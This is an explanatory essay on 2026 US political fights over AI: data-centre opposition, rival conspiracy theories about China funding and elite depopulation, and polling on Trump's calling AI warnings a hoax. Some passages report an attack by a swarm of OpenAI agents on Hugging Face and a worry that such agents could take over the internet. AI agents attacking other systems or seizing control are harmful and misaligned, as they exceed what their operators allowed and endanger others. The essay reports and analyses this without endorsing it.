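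Nobody seems to have measured whether Kremer's role in AI safety has made anyone more receptive to her other beliefs. At a protest in New Jersey that Humans First co-hosted, hardly anyone knew more about the group than its name. The local organiser learned about Kremer's part in January 6 from a journalist that day. Some progressives, however, had written to the organiser beforehand with doubts about joining a group aligned with the right.

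The alliance provoked a counter-reaction. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by Jordan Schachtel, describes a fake grassroots movement built to "infiltrate the right", whose architects "now operate in the shadows". "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety work. Its largest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from the same source. Schachtel is right that the money came from a source many conservatives would dislike, but the Center's role was not secret by then, since an organiser had explained it to a reporter at a New York meeting in March. Kremer says she has taken nothing from the funder's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.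 She won't disclose the size of the loan, which gives suspicious people a reason to keep doubting.

This line of attack began before Humans First existed. In November 2025, Sacks claimed that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI, as Fortune (2025) reports. His evidence was that 83% of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States, but that difference doesn't show who caused it. Humans First later presented itself as openly conservative, and Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, accused it of posing as conservative.

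### Democrats and the left

Democrats attacked the companies in much the same terms as the populists did. *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (Route Fifty, 2025) quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying that Congress had refused to "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires". But some of the companies' critics also criticized a Democrat, Trahan. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) said that her bill with Obernolte "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more power.

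The left-wing site Spitfire News doubts that a common enemy is enough. Its reporter attended the New York meeting, where nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether they feared mass surveillance. Yet Humans First supported DeSantis's AI bill in Florida, which would have required a parent's permission for a child's chatbot account. To enforce that, companies might have to check every user's age by making adults upload identity documents. The reporter also points out that the Trump administration or DeSantis may enforce the laws that progressives help to pass.

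A Spitfire News reporter who is suspicious of AI safety groups repeats an argument that extinction warnings are a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies, which would gain from rules they helped to write. The reporter stops short of saying that "big AI" has fooled everyone. On the right, Schachtel suspects the same network of the opposite aim, restricting the industry. Both infer a hidden purpose from real funding.

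The worry about diverging aims has the most support. The joint organisation lasted a month, and Allen, one of its founders, never accepted that AI would lead to collective ruin, although he thought the warnings could support a movement. Labour groups have a different aim. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) calls for rules on how employers use AI, and the Future of Life Institute also signed that letter. All of these groups could oppose the moratorium together because they didn't have to agree on the content of state laws to reject a ban on them. They would have to agree on the content of a federal law, and Trahan's floor would only partly solve this problem, since they would still have to agree on the minimum.

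## Conspiracy claims for and against data centres

Most people in both parties say they would oppose a data centre near them. There are conspiracy theories on both sides of the issue. Some opponents say a hidden elite is building the centres to control or replace everyone else, and some supporters say China secretly pays the opponents.

### Why people oppose data centres

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area in March 2026, and barely a quarter were in favour. When Gallup asked the same question about nuclear power plants, 53% were opposed. In April it asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources the centres use, including 18% who cited water and 18% who cited energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth gave reasons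 such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share expected higher bills or other costs. Most of the rest objected to AI itself. People in favour mostly hoped for jobs, though Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) points out that the centres provide few jobs for the money they cost.

In a June poll by Reuters (2026) and Ipsos, 77% of respondents feared that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. One Republican respondent also complained that developers and local officials weren't open about their plans. According to Mother Jones, developers often move too fast to involve residents in zoning decisions, or choose not to involve them. None of these complaints depends on a conspiracy, but residents who hear about a project only after the council has approved it have some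 reason to wonder whether other information is being withheld.

The level of opposition varies a good deal between polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts it at only 49% in February and March, about when Gallup found 71%. The answer options probably explain this. Annenberg lets people say that they neither support nor oppose a local data centre, and a quarter of them chose that answer in the summer. Counting only people who took a side, its spring result was

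49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70%

which is close to Gallup's. The table shows opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own area.

| When, in 2026 | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| February–March | 49% | not given | not given | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| March | 71% | a majority | a majority | Gallup |
| June | 57% | about half | about two-thirds | Reuters |
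| June–July | 61% | 54% | 69% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| October | 72% | 58% | 81% | ABC News |

Annenberg's 12-point rise is the best evidence of a change, because the same pollster asked the same question twice. Views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over those months. Opposition was also about as common among people who used AI almost every day (60%) as among those who never used it (64%), so people aren't just using the question to say they dislike AI.

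The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos also asked about new data centres anywhere in the country. It found that 66% of adults opposed them, but 53% of MAGA Republicans were in favour. In a September poll of likely voters by The New York Times and Siena University, Trump voters favoured building them by 49% to 47%, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Many Trump supporters seem to want data centres in the country but not near their homes.

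They are also the people most likely to have a data centre built near them. Mother Jones cites data showing that 75% of the centres under construction are in Republican-leaning states, and a website that counts 268 local opposition groups in 37 states. By autumn, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned construction, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Dawn Vogel, a Republican county supervisor who backed one such moratorium, said the issue was the best use of land and natural resources, not party.

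### From electricity figures to a machine god

*The Data Center Mystery*, by healthranger, is a good example of the theory that data centres have a hidden purpose. Healthranger is Mike Adams, who runs the website NaturalNews. His newsletter shows how someone can start with accurate figures and end up with a conspiracy theory, but it isn't evidence of what data centres are for.

Adams cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 1.5% of the world's supply, and will use nearly twice as much by 2030. He says his own website, which generates hundreds of books a day with AI, runs on less than 200 amps at 115 volts. He argues that surveillance or tracking people's money alone would not require as much electricity as an industrialised nation uses, so the owners must want something far bigger.

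His comparison is easy to check:

200 amps × 115 volts = 23 kilowatts

415 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 47 gigawatts

47 gigawatts ÷ 23 kilowatts ≈ 2 million

The world's data centres use as much power as about two million sites like his. They serve most of the people on Earth, and their 47 gigawatts comes to about 6 watts for each of the world's 8 billion people, less than a typical LED bulb uses. Adams lists cloud storage and streaming among the purposes people have "been told" about, but he never estimates how much power they need. He also doesn't consider that companies might be building more centres because they expect customers to pay for AI.

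He rules out surveillance as too small and turns to the owners' character. He says that they feel like gods and see other people as insects, and that leaked documents reveal a plan to depopulate the Earth and free up water and electricity for AI. The documents would be the best possible evidence of such a plan, but his reference for them is another NaturalNews article. He also takes his electricity figures secondhand from a NaturalNews piece on "sci-fi theories". Seven of his eight references lead to NaturalNews or to his own show.

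Adams concludes from this that the centres will run billions of simulated worlds, where AI beings will grow up before being copied into ours, and that the owners will merge with a superintelligence and live forever. He calls this "the best explanation I can offer". Parts of it draw on public statements: AI companies say they want to build superintelligence, and Sam Altman has published his thoughts on merging with machines. Adams adds the claim of secret killing, for which he has no independent source.

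Near the end, Adams also warns that a superintelligence would have its own goals and would treat humans as rivals for energy. Some AI researchers warn of a version of this risk. Adams then claims that the "globalist elite" could get electricity fastest by engineering a war that kills tens of millions of Americans. Readers who first encounter the AI warning alongside this claim may well think that the two are either both true or both false.

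The surveillance version is less extravagant and has better-known supporters. After Trump told communities that they would end up "backwards and poor" without data centres, the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote that MAGA now meant "mass data centers, flock cameras and surveillance state", according to *Upset About Data Centers?*, a Wall Street Journal column reprinted in Hindustan Times. Flock cameras record number plates. Greene was attacking a policy, and she didn't say that surveillance was the hidden reason for the whole building boom.

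No pollster seems to have asked how many people believe the depopulation story. It doesn't seem to drive most opposition to data centres, since nearly all the reasons people gave Gallup were about resources, pollution, costs and daily life. A few believers could be among those who objected to AI in general.

### The claim that China pays the opponents

Some prominent people have promoted the other theory, that foreign money is behind opposition to data centres. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said of local opposition, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." (Dark money is political spending by undisclosed donors.) On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by wealthy technology investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem as if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might be funding a campaign. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm*,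 a republished NPR report, quotes both men and notes that many of the theory's promoters have investments in AI.

On 4 June Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House energy committee, and two colleagues asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing. Their letter cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI, according to Gizmodo (2026). E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* reports that the letter's sources pointed to funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology. These can be reasons to investigate, but two groups can say the same thing about electricity bills without coordinating. In his press statement, Guthrie treated the existence of a funded campaign as settled, saying that Americans deserve to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign" (E&E News,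 *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*).

Guthrie wrote to David Sacks, among others, to ask for an assessment of the suspicion. Sacks is an investor who co-chairs the science council and regularly hosts All-In, a podcast that had aired the suspicion.

By October, House Speaker Mike Johnson had taken up the claim, calling opposition to data centres a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation) and adding, "It's not a conspiracy theory", according to Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”* (2026). The claim is a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense of the term, which applies whether or not a claim is true.

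### Kevin O'Leary and the Utah groups

Most of these statements did not name any American who had taken Chinese money, but Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor from the television programme Shark Tank, did name people. He is the lead investor in Stratos, a data centre and power complex planned for 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. County commissioners approved it in early May, over the objections of hundreds of protesters.

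O'Leary first blamed China by arguing from motive. In a Fox News interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he asked which adversary would want to stop America from building its grid and developing AI, and answered, "There's only one: it's China." He also claimed that more than 90% of the protesters had been paid, which the Salt Lake Tribune disputes in its reporting. He went further on Fox Business on 11 May. According to the complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. OLeary* (2026), he said data scientists he had hired had discovered "two cells inside of Utah" working for the CCP. He identified them as Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that helps Democratic candidates.

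He offered two kinds of proof. One was an examination of IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, which can give a rough location but can't show who paid the person using the device. The other was a Form 990, the yearly return that American nonprofits file with the tax authorities, which he called "irrefutable", according to FOX 13 News. NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. The group says O'Leary had alleged millions. A return for 2024 also couldn't show who paid for protests in 2026.

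The groups denied the charge, and the Alliance for Better Utah titled its reply *The only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada*. On 25 June O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China or the CCP funded the two groups or the people he had named, though he didn't call the accusation false. He told FOX 13 News that he posted the statement after receiving a letter demanding that he clarify his position.

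On 15 July Joshua Kanter, the Alliance's founder, and Gabrielle Finlayson of Elevate sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation over what they called a "weekslong smear campaign", as KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026) reports. Fox had reported O'Leary's statement and apologised. It says it corrected the record on every programme where he made the comments, and that it will fight the case. The plaintiffs told the court that these corrections "fail to even remotely address the harms", according to Courthouse News.

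O'Leary agreed to shrink Stratos to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the Utah Senate, a Republican, raised concerns.

### What investigators have found

The People's Republic of China (PRC) has in fact tried to influence this debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans, and probably worked for a private firm with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips saying that data centres were raising household electricity bills, then posted these on X with links to genuine news stories about the electricity market.

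OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning that the posts hardly spread beyond the operation's own accounts. One of its investigators said some had "like three views". Ben Nimmo, who leads the team, told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that the operators had tried to interfere in it without any sign of success. OpenAI depends on new data centres and would have gained from showing that its opponents were being manipulated, so its finding that the campaign failed is fairly credible. But it could see only what people did with ChatGPT, so it would have missed operators who used a Chinese model.

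Darren Linvill, whose centre at Clemson University tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR that China's networks of fake accounts were posting little about data centres, though he couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers. In August, X published its own findings on suspected Chinese accounts, with images similar to those OpenAI had published. Andy Masley, who has worked to debunk exaggerated claims about data centres' water use, thought those accounts looked more like an ordinary bot farm seeking attention.

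Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media spreading criticism of American data centres. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) shows that most of the material was accurate American journalism that they had reposted or translated. One example was thermal footage that the public broadcaster PBS had filmed. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

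Several Republican letters rely instead on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes cryptocurrency. Popular Information examined the three routes of foreign influence described in the report. The first is Chinese state media, and one of the report's examples is a video with about 1,200 views. The second is Neville Roy Singham, an American socialist living in Shanghai. The report cites a small left-wing party that he may or may not fund, and that party had helped to organise in 11 of the more than 500 places with new restrictions, or about 2%. The third is two European billionaires, and the report shows that their foundations had given grants to groups that signed a letter calling for a moratorium. The report also describes much of the opposition as "indisputably authentic".

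A real but small operation is weak evidence for a large one because it would probably exist either way. Suppose that if China were secretly funding the American opposition, investigators would have a 95% chance of finding accounts like the ones OpenAI banned. If China were funding nobody, the chance might still be 80%, since foreign operators join in many American arguments that they did nothing to start. Finding the accounts then multiplies the odds of secret funding by

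0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

which barely changes them. Gallup's 71% would amount to roughly 190 million adults, and a few posts that almost nobody saw can't have persuaded them.

Some people exaggerated OpenAI's finding when they repeated it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) uses "fuel" in its headline, but its first sentence says only that the accounts "sought" to stir up opposition. Some politicians made only the weaker claim. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused Beijing of exploiting the debate but said that there are "legitimate questions about data centres", according to Madhyamam (2026).

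### Conservatives who reject the China story

*Data Center Gaslighting* (Dragu, 2026) objects to "blaming foreign actors for real resistance". It appeared in The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group that has suspected communist plots in American life since the 1950s. Many of the people resisting data centres are conservatives who live near the sites and know that nobody is paying them. This may explain why the magazine ran the objection, even though one would expect its readers to be especially ready to believe that Beijing was secretly directing a protest movement.

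The accusation doesn't seem to have won over many other Republicans either. After five months of such statements, 58% of Republicans in the ABC poll still opposed a data centre in their community. One Republican candidate for governor of Alabama called fears about data centres "bullcrap" in July but was campaigning for strict regulation by October.

### How the two stories compare

In both stories, a powerful group secretly pursues a harmful aim, and this hidden motive replaces the ones people openly admit. Adams ignores that the companies want to sell computing, and Johnson ignores that the residents want quiet and affordable electricity.

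The claim that China is behind the opposition to data centres is more plausible than the depopulation claim, because the Chinese government does run covert campaigns. The narrowest version, that Beijing has paid an activist somewhere, could easily be true, since only a few people would have to keep the secret. But it would not explain 268 local groups or the Republican officials who voted for moratoriums. Burgum combined a broad claim with a narrow one when he said in the same sentence that the opposition is "not organic and local" and that "some of this" is foreign money. Proving the narrow claim would not establish the broad one. The depopulation claim has no such modest version, because a plan to kill much of humanity would need a great many people to keep it secret.

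People can arrive at the China story by reasoning much as Adams does. PJ Media's *China's Data Center Psyop and the 100,000% Rounding Error* (2026) starts from a real mistake, a figure in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* that overstated water use about a thousandfold. The writer adds that Hao reportedly lives in Hong Kong and that the controversy came from nowhere in the summer of 2026, and concludes that the controversy is a Chinese psyop. But 71% of Americans already opposed local data centres in March. Even if the 18% of opponents who mentioned water had all changed their minds on hearing of the error, about 58% of Americans would still have been opposed (0.82 × 71).

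Adams gains readers from his story, and in the same newsletter he promotes his own AI services as the good kind of AI. The China story helps investors in data centres and politicians who support the centres against their voters' wishes. O'Leary was defending a project he had invested in, and Guthrie was under pressure over data centres in his district. A former employee of Riot Platforms, which runs large data centres, wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report. TechNet, the technology industry's lobby group, welcomed Guthrie's request for an investigation.

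The industry's defenders can also use the depopulation story, because it makes ordinary opponents look foolish. PJ Media compares the opposition to the panic over 5G. Adams's claims do not help local groups that complain about noise or water.

None of this proves that anyone invented the China story to protect an investment. O'Leary may have been sincere when he made his accusation, since people readily believe what suits them. Concluding that the industry is behind the story because it benefits would repeat his mistake. He asked who would want to stop data centres and took the answer as proof of who was doing it.

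## The claim that AI warnings are a hoax, September 2026

In September 2026 President Trump made a much broader accusation than O'Leary's, saying that the fear of AI taking over the world was a hoax and that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres. He was responding to some of the industry's leaders, who had just asked for AI development to slow down.

### From Amodei's essay to the president's posts

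On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives two of his reasons: AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed over the weekend, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman wrote that competitive pressure shouldn't justify recklessness, and asked the government to help with international coordination.

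*I am the Hoax Buster* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump first responded on Sunday in Ireland, where he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday he published six posts on Truth Social. He wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. According to Gulf News, he called opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, conceding that an AI company can do something dangerous.

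Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during a podcast interview, and they agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the same day that AI posed "unprecedented risks".

On Tuesday Johnson told reporters what he thought the president had meant. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years. That's a hoax." This is much milder than Trump's claim, because Johnson was mainly accusing people of exaggerating, which they can do sincerely. But he also said, without naming anyone responsible, that "a catastrophe is created" and that the media then gets worked up about it.

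He also rejected a claim that few of the people warning about AI believe. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who gives that figure may still think humanity will probably survive.

### What the posts allege

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so calling a warning a hoax means that the people giving it know it is false. Trump's posts contain several elements of a conspiracy theory. He described a group, though he identified only Amodei as a member, and said it had a harmful aim, to hold back AI and data centres for China's benefit.

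It is less clear what the group is supposed to be hiding. Amodei published his essay under his own name, and Altman and Musk agreed with him in public, so the secret would have to be what they really believe or want, which Trump did not specify. His posts therefore frame the warnings as a conspiracy without offering a full theory. He also mentioned China only as the party that was pleased, which lets readers suspect that Beijing is behind the warnings, though he did not claim this.

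Internal messages in which lab leaders dismissed the danger would support the claim of a hoax. The public evidence is against it, since one Anthropic researcher quit that month over the danger. Someone who believes the claim could answer that the staff are sincere and only the executives are lying. A plot that small would be easier to hide, but it would not explain why OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

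Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". ABC News treats this as criticism of AI leaders' business sense, though readers could take it as a hint of a hidden motive. But people are usually more credible when they argue against their own interests, so if regulation would ruin AI companies, that is a reason to believe their leaders' warnings.

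He also compared the warnings with the investigation into his links with Russia, his two impeachments and the "Global Warming Scam". Someone who already thinks those were hoaxes can put the AI warnings in the same category without learning anything about AI.

### Reasons for doubt that need no plot

A better case against the warnings doesn't require anyone to be lying. It rests partly on earlier alarms that came to nothing. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember such episodes have some reason to discount the industry's next warning.

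Failed predictions count for more when they are specific. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10% over a decade and the same every year. The chance of getting through three years unharmed is then

0.9^(3/10) ≈ 97%

so three quiet years are almost as likely if the warning is right as if there is no danger at all. People can also only ever observe that predictions of extinction have failed, because nobody would be left to observe a correct one. Amodei's worry about the internet is easier to test, since his 6 to 12 months end in September 2027. Even then he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of it, and a capable swarm might never try.

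Another part of the case is that large companies can gain from regulation. If safety audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half. Leading companies that agreed to slow down together would also compete less fiercely, much as producers do when they agree to limit output. This can be a problem even if nobody hides anything and everybody believes the warnings. But the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers of very large models, so start-ups would mostly avoid its costs.

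This argument contradicts Trump's question about bankruptcy. The big companies have an ordinary commercial reason to ask for regulation if it protects them, but not if it would ruin them.

Like Trump, Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, is suspicious of the AI companies, but she draws the opposite conclusion. In a statement that Truthout quotes, she said that people can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict rules that the companies don't write. Truthout says the companies have asked for self-regulation instead of government oversight, whereas the Associated Press reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk want more oversight. The companies could want both if they expect to have a large say in the rules.

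The argument about China is probably the most persuasive to Trump's voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries. A person can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and that it would be more dangerous if China had the best AI.

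Slowing down helps China only if China doesn't slow down too. Trump wrote that President Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan points out that Trump didn't say where Xi had announced this. China's minister of state security had warned on Sunday that AI endangered his country's security because foreign powers could use it, but that might be a reason for China to speed up. Altman's proposal for coordination depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

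### The charge against "doomers"

David Sacks questioned the motives of "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, before Trump did. In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. A month later Sacks claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had turned Americans against AI.

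The money is real. Besides its grants to the Center for AI Safety, Open Philanthropy paid for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in October 2023 that these fellows were placed through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Voters can reasonably object when a private donor pays for staff who advise legislators on a subject he cares about, particularly if he has money in the industry.

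Sacks also alleges that the recipients act together on the funder's instructions. The grants don't show that, because a funder can choose people who already agree with it without telling them what to say. His other claim is that the money changed public opinion, but concern about AI was already common in 2021, before ChatGPT and before most of this funding. Many of the worries people report are also about jobs, privacy and electricity bills, which are not the main concerns of groups that warn about extinction.

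If a funded network had steered policy, it would probably have won more. State AI laws and the defeat of the moratorium had plenty of other supporters, and at the federal level the administration sided with the people Sacks favored. The same standard should apply to AI investors, who also spend money on politics. Their donations show what they want, but showing a secret plan would take further evidence.

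Some critics apply the term "conspiracy theory" to the AI industry's own beliefs. In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven published *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* in MIT Technology Review. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Heaven argues that belief in AGI persists for many of the same reasons that conspiracy theories do, including that the idea is vague enough to survive failed predictions and that believers feel they have seen a truth others are missing.

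Belief in AGI is not a conspiracy theory by Keeley's definition, because it doesn't attribute events to a group acting in secret. Companies announce that they are trying to build AGI and raise money by saying so. Heaven's real complaint is that nobody can say what would prove the believers wrong, which is fair when someone keeps postponing the predicted date or changing the definition of AGI. The complaint has less force against specific warnings such as Amodei's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not AGI by most definitions, and people can investigate what those agents did without agreeing on whether AGI is possible.

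### How party cues work

When a president calls a warning a hoax, he gives his supporters a party cue. Few voters have time to study AI, so many rely on the judgement of a politician they trust. Others adopt a position because their side now holds it. Cues should therefore most affect people who know little about a subject or feel strongly attached to the party.

It is difficult to show that a cue has changed anyone's mind. A Republican who agrees with Trump about taxes may have held that view for years, or may support Trump because of it. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found a way to separate loyalty to Trump from conviction. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues at different times, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him.

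In an online survey in January 2017, around the time Trump first took office, Americans answered questions about policies such as raising the minimum wage to over $10 an hour. Each person was randomly assigned to read that Trump supported the liberal position, to read that he supported the conservative one, or to get the question with no mention of him. Because the groups were otherwise alike, any difference in their average answers beyond chance had to come from what they read about Trump.

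Republicans moved towards whichever position they had read was Trump's, including the liberal one. If they had chosen their positions out of conservative conviction, reading that he held a liberal position should have had little effect on them. Those who followed him most readily were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who called themselves conservatives. Barber and Pope conclude that for many people loyalty to the group matters more than ideological principle.

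The experiment is an imperfect guide to September 2026. People saw a single cue just before they answered, and some may have expressed loyalty to Trump without lastingly changing their minds. Republicans who follow AI will also have heard Steve Bannon call for federal action. And Trump's supporters don't always follow him, as when an audience booed him over his booster shot.

### Whether the posts changed opinion

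YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist on September 18 to 21, four days after the posts. In it, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Democrats were already the more worried party on several questions before September, and one poll can't show a change, so the 24-point gap between the parties doesn't establish that Republicans had taken Trump's cue.

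In the same week, however, a CBS News poll found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. People who expected job losses were more pessimistic about AI in general, while party made little difference. The two polls may be compatible, because the parties can differ in how many people choose an answer as strong as "very serious" even when majorities of both see some danger.

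YouGov asked about the speed of AI development in earlier polls. The table shows the share of each group who thought it was too fast.

| Dates, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 9–11 | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| About June 1 | 71% | not given | 66% |
| July 25–27 | 68% | 65% | 56% |

Republicans seem to have become 12 points less worried by July, well before Trump's posts. But some of that fall probably comes from the answer options. In May the three answers that YouGov (2026) reports add up to 100%, so nobody appears as unsure. In July YouGov found 63% of all adults saying "too quickly", 24% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", which leaves 11% who gave none of these answers. Counting only people who picked one of the three, the July figure is

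63 ÷ 89 = 71%

the same as the total in May. If each party also had 11% unsure, the adjusted July figures would be about 76% for Democrats and 63% for Republicans.

The AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28, in which almost nobody was unsure, found 76% and 54%. The change from July is then

Republicans: 54 − 63 = −9 points

Democrats: 76 − 76 = 0 points

If the news of those two months had affected both parties equally and only Trump's posts had pushed them apart, the posts would have lowered the share of Republicans holding the view by 9 points. This is the strongest evidence of an effect in these polls, but it is weak. With about 500 Republicans in each poll, the margin of error on the change among Republicans alone is around 8 points. The two pollsters also recruit people differently, and the adjustment depends on a guess about who was unsure. There is no such evidence on regulation, where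 Republicans' answers barely changed between the spring and October.

The assumption about the news is doubtful too. Amodei's essay, the agreement of Altman and Musk, the researcher's resignation and Trump's posts all came within about two weeks, while people were still hearing about the July attack. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the warnings made Republicans more worried and Trump's posts made them less worried, the two effects could cancel out, and a poll would show no change among Republicans even though the posts had influenced them.

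Democrats may also have reacted to the posts. Someone who dislikes Trump may take a danger more seriously after hearing him call it a hoax. If so, comparing the parties would exaggerate how far Republicans moved.

A poll with interviews from 10 to 18 September would help, because comparing answers from Sunday 13 and Tuesday 15 could show whether opinion shifted when the posts appeared. The window is small, though, since Amodei's essay had appeared only two days earlier and Trump had already spoken in Ireland. Interviewing the same people before and after the posts would remove differences between samples. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters again on 2 to 5 October whether AI was advancing too quickly. Repeated questions like this can show whether Republicans changed their views, but can't explain why they did.

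An experiment on Barber and Pope's model could show why. Researchers would let some Republicans read Trump's words about the hoax and give others the same questions without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, they would need this many Republicans in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

That is several times the number of people in an ordinary national poll. An experiment now would also probably underestimate the original effect, because some participants would already have heard about the posts.

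There is little sign that the posts helped Trump himself. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll published the day after the posts gave Republicans a small lead on which party voters trusted with AI, the only good news for them in that poll. AP-NORC and ABC later found small leads for Democrats, though again with different methods.

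### The comparison with climate change

Climate change, which Trump used as a comparison, became a more partisan issue after the late 1990s. When Gallup asked at that time whether the effects of global warming had already begun, about half of each party said yes. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans did. Between those polls, in 2003, Republican Senator James Inhofe made a claim much like Trump's, calling the threat of catastrophic warming a hoax. In 2012, Trump wrote that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to hurt American manufacturing.

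But Republican leaders did not all agree. John McCain, their presidential candidate in 2008, campaigned for limits on emissions, and opinion had divided anyway. Democrats accounted for most of the change in those ten years, so cues from Republicans who denied the problem can't be the main cause.

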